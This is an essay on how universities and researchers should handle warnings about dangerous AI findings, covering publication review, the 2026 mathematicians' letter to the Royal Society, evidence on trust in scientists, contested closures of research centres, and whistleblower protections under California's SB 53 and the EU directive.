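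A method may also become subject to the export rules if a laboratory decides on its own to keep it secret because it is dangerous. The research regains its protection from the rules once every restriction on publishing it has ended. Researchers can also voluntarily submit a paper to the US government for review without losing that protection, provided they publish in line with the outcome. A team that wants advice on a hazard is therefore legally safer asking the government than giving a sponsor the final say over publication.

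### Who inside a university should decide

The scientist who made the discovery understands it best but shouldn't decide alone. In 2016 Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called the reason the "unilateralist's curse". Suppose ten laboratories independently discover the same dangerous method, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that at least one of them publishes is 65 percent, so the least cautious laboratory in effect decides for everyone.

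Giving many people a veto creates the opposite problem. If a warning needs approval from the department head, the lawyers, the press office and the vice president for research, and each independently blocks one good warning in five, only 41 percent of good warnings get through. Some of these people also have reasons to prefer silence, such as a sponsor to please or a lawsuit to avoid.

Most universities have an office that can help with part of the decision to publish. Stony Brook University's *Fundamental Research*, for example, tells researchers to consult the university's research security office before they accept terms that restrict participation by nationality. Such an office can judge whether a contract endangers the exemption from export rules, but not whether a flaw in a model would help someone carry out a poisoning.

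Researchers can't count on the government for an answer either. In July 2026 the United States replaced its 2024 policy on dual-use biology (UCLA, 2026). The new policy, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, requires everyone involved in a project to confirm before it starts that it isn't prohibited. But the National Institutes of Health told the New York Times that the policy doesn't prohibit computer-based research "unless it involves an entity of concern". Hanke also said scientists don't agree on how to judge the danger of a virus designed by an AI model.

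A small standing panel would be a better choice than a lone scientist or a chain of administrators. It would need someone who understands the model, someone who understands the possible harm, and a member from outside the university, but nobody who raises money from the company concerned. Germany's local committees on security-relevant research could do this, since they already advise on misuse. The panel should be able to delay publication of dangerous details, but not the news that a danger exists. This would keep the limit on publication as narrow as the UNESCO Recommendation requires. The researcher should be able to appeal, and should be free to publish if the panel hasn't decided within, say, a week. When a product is already injuring patients, the hospital's senior doctor should be able to warn them the same day without asking the panel.

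## What happens when institutions and researchers warn

Even a well-judged warning does little good unless somebody acts on it. In September 2026 a group of mathematicians asked the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, to back their warning.

### The letter to the Royal Society

On September 16, 42 mathematicians who are fellows or foreign members of the Society wrote to its president, the geneticist Paul Nurse. Their *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* begins with their "extreme concern about the pace of development of AI" and what it means for humanity. According to *МАТЕМАТИКИ ГОВОРЯТЬ ПРО НАДЗВИЧАЙНУ ЗАГРОЗУ ВІД ШІ* (Коваленко, 2026), they asked the Society to recognise publicly that the situation was an emergency and to use its influence to get that message to the government and the media. They did not propose specific regulations or a moratorium, which made the letter easier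 to sign but left ministers without a definite proposal to act on.

The mathematicians drew their evidence from their own field. They wrote that in three months, the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic had gone from about the level of a strong student to solving several open research problems. They inferred that AI could advance just as quickly in hacking, autonomous weapons, biological and chemical agents, and disinformation, and that it would be too late to respond if society waited until everyone could see the danger.

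These mathematicians are among the people best placed to judge how hard a proof is, so their account of the speed of progress deserves a lot of weight. It is weaker evidence about other fields. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, so a model can train on huge numbers of problems without human help, whereas someone designing a pathogen has to test it in a laboratory. Progress in mathematics is probably a better guide to progress in hacking, where a program can also check quickly whether an attack has worked.

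The signatories stated that "none of us have any significant involvement with AI companies". Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, explained why this mattered. People kept asking whether talk of extinction was just hype from the companies, and mathematicians could see for themselves that the speed of development was worrying. Executives at those companies had recently put the chance of human extinction within a decade at 10 percent, as Luckhurst (2026) reported in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*

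Barring people with company ties from signing also excludes some of those who know the systems best. Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, published Green's post and supported the letter, but couldn't sign it because of past collaborations with the AI industry.

Other mathematicians could add their names to a companion document, *Mathematicians concerned about the pace of development of AI* (2026). The total had reached almost 200 by the next day, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026), and by November another 500 mathematicians had endorsed the letter. The original 42 signatories are about 2 percent of the Society's roughly 1,800 fellows and foreign members, though the organisers approached only mathematicians. In the same month as the letter, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, issued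 a separate declaration. The medallists complained of a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and their discipline, according to Howlett's *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* (2026).

### What the academies said

On October 29 the Royal Society hosted a conference on mathematics in the age of AI. About 300 people attended at its London headquarters and another 700 took part online. Green convened it with Jon Keating, a fellow Oxford mathematician, to look for a "constructive path", and some of the talks dealt with recent number theory. Luckhurst doubted that a conference was what the signatories had in mind. It did give them a prominent platform, which is a university's role under the Chicago doctrine of neutrality, but they had asked the Society itself to speak.

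Nurse does not appear to have declared an emergency, or published any reply to the letter, by early December. The president's annual Anniversary Day Address would have been a natural occasion. *The Musk-shaped holes in the Anniversary Day Address* (Curry, 2026) quotes passages in which Nurse said that the Society uses its influence to ensure that science benefits humanity and is committed to "the responsible use of new technologies", but none that mention AI. Curry's complaint was instead that the Society had failed to act against Elon Musk, who is a fellow. Musk also founded xAI, which builds frontier models, so if the Society declared an AI emergency it would be criticising a fellow's business. Nurse promised a revised code of conduct that will take fellows' employers into account.

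The Society had already taken an official position on AI risk. After the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, it joined Britain's three other national academies in a statement, which the Academy of Medical Sciences published as *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The academies called for systems to reduce both the immediate harms of AI and "longer-term concerns surrounding existential risk". They stressed the immediate harms more, partly because these could erode trust and slow the adoption of useful technology. In the text on the British Academy's website, they also promised that their experts would help with "horizon scanning and responding to risks".

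The Society would therefore struggle to argue that extinction is outside its remit. The 2023 statement contained no deadline or burdensome requests, which is probably why four academies could agree on it. The 2026 signatories could reasonably ask what the promised horizon scanning had found.

The US National Academies responded to the September news by describing their own work. *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety* (Kearney, 2026) listed studies of AI in research, employment, biotechnology and cybersecurity. Neil Shubin, president of the National Academy of Sciences, said the academies were looking for ways to explore how AI could be "pursued and applied safely and for the benefit of all". Neither Shubin nor the article took a position on how fast companies should develop AI.

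Some of the studies still contained warnings. The experts on cybersecurity concluded that AI would increase the risks in the near term, though investment and coordination could make systems safer in the long run. That kind of conclusion is more useful to an official than the word "emergency". The weakness of the American approach is that it is slow. A full study by the National Academies often takes more than a year, and the mathematicians were alarmed by what had happened in three months. The cybersecurity work was a "rapid expert consultation", a shorter format that suits the subject better.

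### Whether warnings change anything

Scientists have sometimes changed policy by warning. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, reported that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. The US National Academy of Sciences broadly supported them in 1976, the United States banned most sprays containing the gases in 1978, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987. But their warning was about a particular product that manufacturers could replace in most spray cans at little cost, whereas frontier AI models have no cheap substitute.

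Earlier warnings about AI had mixed results. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking laboratories to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including many academics, but no leading laboratory paused. That May, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read the sentence to the European Parliament in September, and Britain held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November.

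The second warning had more visible success, but its signatories also asked for much less. It is impossible to work out how much of that success was due to the academics, because company chiefs had signed too and the popularity of ChatGPT had already made ministers pay attention to AI.

A narrower warning got a quicker result. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university centre that studied online abuse, reported finding more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B. Companies had used LAION-5B, a public list of billions of images, to train image generators. LAION, the German nonprofit behind the list, took it offline that month and released a cleaned version the following August. The possible harm was obvious, others could check the evidence, and one small organisation could fix much of the problem. However, models already trained on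 the old list stayed in use.

Warnings can also change what other scientists do. Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in the summer of 2026 and immediately announced that he was moving from mathematics to AI safety, partly because he feared that AI could kill everyone. In September he set up the Mathematical AI Safety Institute and asked Timothy Gowers, an earlier medallist, to join its scientific advisory panel. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) recalled worrying more about climate change until then. Gowers was less concerned about AI than Tsimerman, but agreed to join and decided to think about the risk properly.

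A scientist who gives up a career to work on a danger is more convincing than one who only signs a letter. Tsimerman's sacrifice may be smaller than it looks, because he also saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed. To recruit mathematicians, he argues that if they cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. The multiplication is right, but nobody can show that a group of mathematicians would reduce the risk by that much. He accepts that an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more, especially in the short term.

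In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three survey experiments on public opinion, with 10,800 participants in total. They showed people headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, about its immediate harms, or about its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried participants much more whichever headlines they read. This is evidence against Sarah Shoker's objection that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present dangers, at least among the public. Policymakers with limited time might still have to choose between them. The experiments also tested headlines rather than official warnings from scientists, and measured opinions soon after people had read them.

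### Whether speaking out costs trust

The strongest evidence that an institution can lose trust by taking sides comes from a study of the journal *Nature*, which endorsed Joe Biden for president in October 2020. The following summer, Floyd Zhang surveyed 4,260 Americans, telling a random selection of them about the endorsement and showing the others something unrelated. In the results, published in 2023, Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less than those who didn't. When Zhang offered them articles about Covid vaccines, far fewer of them asked for ones from *Nature*. They also lost some trust in scientists generally. Among Biden supporters, the gains in trust were small and mostly too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Learning of the endorsement barely changed anyone's opinion of either candidate.

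When *Nature* endorsed a candidate, it told readers whom to vote for, a question on which its editors have no special expertise and about half the country was bound to disagree. A hospital that says a chatbot recommends lethal doses is reporting something it has checked, and patients in both parties want to avoid being poisoned, so Zhang's result has little bearing on its warning. The result is more relevant to a university that officially calls for a slowdown in AI development, especially in the United States, where the president has called talk of AI's risks to humanity a hoax. If the subject becomes a test of party loyalty, even a purely technical warning could make the president's supporters trust the institution less.

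In an experiment published in 2017, John Kotcher and colleagues tested whether a scientist loses credibility by warning about risks or advocating action. They showed 1,235 Americans different versions of a social media post by a fictional climate scientist. He either only reported a finding, described the risks, discussed the pros and cons of different solutions, called for action in general terms, backed limits on emissions from coal plants, or recommended building more nuclear power stations. His credibility was lower only when he recommended nuclear power, and about equally high in the other versions.

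That is encouraging for researchers who want to warn about AI, since general calls for action did no detectable harm. It also suggests that which policy researchers advocate matters more than whether they advocate one. But the participants read a single post from a man they had never heard of. They might judge a university more harshly, or any scientist who makes repeated appeals.

Viktoria Cologna and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people in 68 countries and found that 83 percent thought scientists should communicate with the public. Fifty-two percent thought scientists should be more involved in making policy, and 23 percent thought they should not actively advocate for particular policies. Average trust in scientists was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. People trusted scientists' honesty less than their competence, and 57 percent believed that most scientists are honest.

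These answers don't contradict Zhang's results. People may approve of advocacy while imagining scientists who agree with them, and object when the advice goes against their side. The survey recorded opinions at one moment, so it can't show how trust changes after an institution takes a position. Nobody seems to have run the most useful experiment here, which would show people the same AI warning, randomly attributed to a university, a named professor, an academy or a company, and then measure both their trust and what they did.

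### What followed the climate declarations

In July 2019, networks representing more than 7,000 colleges and universities declared a climate emergency. They backed a plan to put more resources into climate research, teach more about the environment, and become carbon neutral by 2030, or by 2050 at the latest.

The University of California was among them, and its record shows how hard it is to attribute an institution's later actions to a declaration. Two months after the declaration, its investment officers announced that they were selling the university's fossil fuel holdings, and they finished in 2020. But they gave financial risk as the reason. The university had also promised in 2013, six years before it declared an emergency, to make its operations carbon neutral by 2025. In 2023 it replaced that target, which would have relied heavily on buying carbon offsets, with a plan to cut its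 emissions by 90 percent by 2045. The new plan is arguably more honest, since offsets often don't deliver the promised reductions, but its deadline is two decades later.

The declaration may still have helped, for example by giving students something to quote in budget meetings. Measuring its effect would require comparing universities that declared an emergency with similar ones that didn't, and allowing for the likelihood that greener universities were more willing to declare one. The number of signatories doesn't show that the declaration had an effect, because signing took little effort.

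A university can measure and cut its own emissions, but it has no similar share of the danger from frontier models because it doesn't build them. An AI emergency declaration would therefore need to commit the university to things it controls, such as creating a number of permanent posts in safety research by a certain year or publishing its contracts with AI companies. A university that won't make such commitments would gain little by declaring an emergency, and members who disagree would still have to live with the official view.

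### Stanford, Harvard and Oxford

Researchers who study or warn about harms sometimes lose their positions, but the reasons are hard to establish. In three prominent cases, the researchers and the universities gave different explanations.

The Stanford Internet Observatory, where Thiel found the abuse images, also tracked false claims about elections, and during the 2020 election it and its partners reported some of them to social media companies. Republicans in Congress, led by Representative Jim Jordan, accused it of helping the government censor conservatives and demanded its records, and activists sued. In June 2024 the newsletter Platformer reported that Stanford was winding the observatory down after spending millions of dollars on legal costs. Its founder, Alex Stamos, had already stepped back, and Stanford had not renewed the contract of its research manager, Renée DiResta.

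Stanford denied that it was dismantling the observatory because of outside pressure. It said that the work on child safety would continue under new leadership and that the founding grants would soon run out. It also condemned the lawsuits and congressional investigations for chilling research. Outside pressure and expiring grants could both have contributed, because a centre fighting subpoenas will struggle to raise new money. Jordan's supporters would say that the observatory brought the trouble on itself by going beyond research and passing reports to the platforms. The election research ended, while the less divisive work on child safety survived.

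Joan Donovan led a research project on media manipulation at Harvard's Kennedy School of Government. The school decided to end the project by the summer of 2024, and Donovan left for Boston University in 2023. That December she filed a complaint with federal and state authorities, alleging that Harvard had acted to please Meta after a $500 million gift from Mark Zuckerberg's charity. She said the dean began questioning her work soon after a former Facebook executive objected to it at an October 2021 meeting with the school's supporters.

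Harvard replied that its rules require a faculty member to lead every research project, that Donovan was staff, and that it had looked for a faculty sponsor and failed to find one. It said it had not fired her and that most of her team had stayed on in other roles. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the donor, denied any part in her departure. Former colleagues disputed parts of Donovan's account in a later investigation by *The Chronicle of Higher Education*. A list of the school's other staff-led projects and their outcomes would help show whether Harvard applied its rule evenly.

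The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford did more than almost any other university centre to make the dangers of advanced AI a subject of research. Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, and Oxford closed it on April 16, 2024. According to the institute, the Faculty of Philosophy froze its hiring and fundraising in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. Bostrom blamed bureaucracy for the closure. Oxford said only that it regularly reviews how it organises research, that it recognised the institute's contribution to the field, and that researchers elsewhere in the university would probably continue the work.

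The two scandals that many people linked to the closure came too late to explain a freeze that started in 2020, though they may have made the final decision easier. Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, which had supported similar research, collapsed in November 2022, and a racist email that Bostrom had written in the 1990s came to light in January 2023. There is no good evidence that Oxford closed the institute because of its warnings. An institute that hired quickly, spent donors' money and had little to do with the faculty's teaching could have irritated a philosophy department whatever its subject.

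Most of the people affected in these cases depended on grants and fixed-term contracts. A university can let such contracts expire without dismissing anyone or giving a reason that anyone could challenge. This makes retaliation easy to hide, and people can easily suspect it when the money has simply run out.

Public attacks are a more common consequence. In 2021 *Nature* surveyed 321 scientists who had talked to the media about Covid. Fifteen percent had received death threats, and 22 percent threats of physical or sexual violence. Scientists with bad experiences were probably more likely to answer, so the true rates may be lower. AI warnings have so far caused less public anger than lockdowns and vaccines did, but researchers who recommend closing a profitable business can expect some anger.

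### Whom the whistleblower laws protect

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some people who warn about frontier models. A developer may not punish a covered employee who reports a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

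The protection is narrow even inside the companies. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or deal with the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another department who discovers a danger may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. It doesn't cover warnings to journalists, or warnings about a chatbot that harms patients one at a time. It doesn't protect professors and students who test a model from outside, because they don't work for the developer. The METR staff with employee-like access to Anthropic probably aren't protected either, since METR employs them.

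The European Union's whistleblower directive of 2019 covers far more people. It protects anyone who learns of a breach in a work-related context, including civil servants, contractors, volunteers, unpaid trainees, job applicants and former staff. An employer that punishes someone who has made a report has to prove that it acted for another reason. The directive also shields people from liability for breaking a confidentiality agreement if they had reasonable grounds to think they needed to break it to reveal the breach.

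People normally have to report a breach to their organisation or the authorities before they tell the public. They can go public if nobody takes appropriate action within the time limit, usually three months. They can go public immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. A chatbot that recommends lethal doses could qualify as such a danger.

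But the directive protects reports of breaches of certain EU laws, not reports of dangers in general. It was due to start covering breaches of the EU's AI Act in August 2026. A scientist who finds that a legal model could help someone make a pathogen may have no breach to report. The AI Act also exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, which excludes many of the models that universities build.

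| Person who gives the warning | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive |
|---|---|---|
| Safety engineer at a frontier developer | Protected | Protected when reporting a breach |
| Visiting researcher at the company whom a university employs | Probably not protected | Probably protected when reporting a breach |
| Professor who tests the company's product from outside | Not protected | Arguably protected, if the professor found the breach through work |
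| Doctoral student without an employment contract | Not protected | Protected if the student counts as a trainee or volunteer |

Other laws fill some of the gaps. A separate California statute covers good-faith reports by employees of state bodies, including the University of California, about conditions that may significantly threaten public health or safety. This suits AI researchers better because it doesn't require anyone to have broken a law. It doesn't cover students who aren't employees, or staff at private universities such as Stanford.

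### What a university policy would have to add

A university could close most of these gaps itself. Its policy should cover everyone who does research under its name, including students, unpaid visitors and people whose salaries come from elsewhere. It should protect people who report serious dangers, including legal ones. It should also protect people who turn out to be wrong, provided they had reasonable grounds.

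The policy would also have to cover the ways universities get rid of people in practice. In retaliation for a warning, a supervisor might stop answering a doctoral student's emails, a visiting researcher from abroad could lose the sponsorship behind a visa, and a postdoctoral researcher could be refused another contract. A good rule would borrow from the European directive and make the university show, for perhaps two years after a warning, that any such decision had another cause. Under that rule, Harvard would have had to produce its record on other projects led by staff, and Oxford would have had to give more than a one-sentence explanation of its hiring freeze. Either university might have done so easily. A centre that had run out of money could still close, because its accounts would show the shortfall.

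Someone outside the researcher's department should receive the reports, and people should be able to appeal to someone outside the university, since the dean may want the gift. The university would need to write these promises into employment contracts and student regulations, because a statement on a website is hard to enforce. It should also refuse company contracts that forbid protected reports. Even then, it couldn't stop a company from closing a researcher's account, as Facebook did to the team behind the Ad Observatory, or a member of Congress from demanding the researcher's emails.
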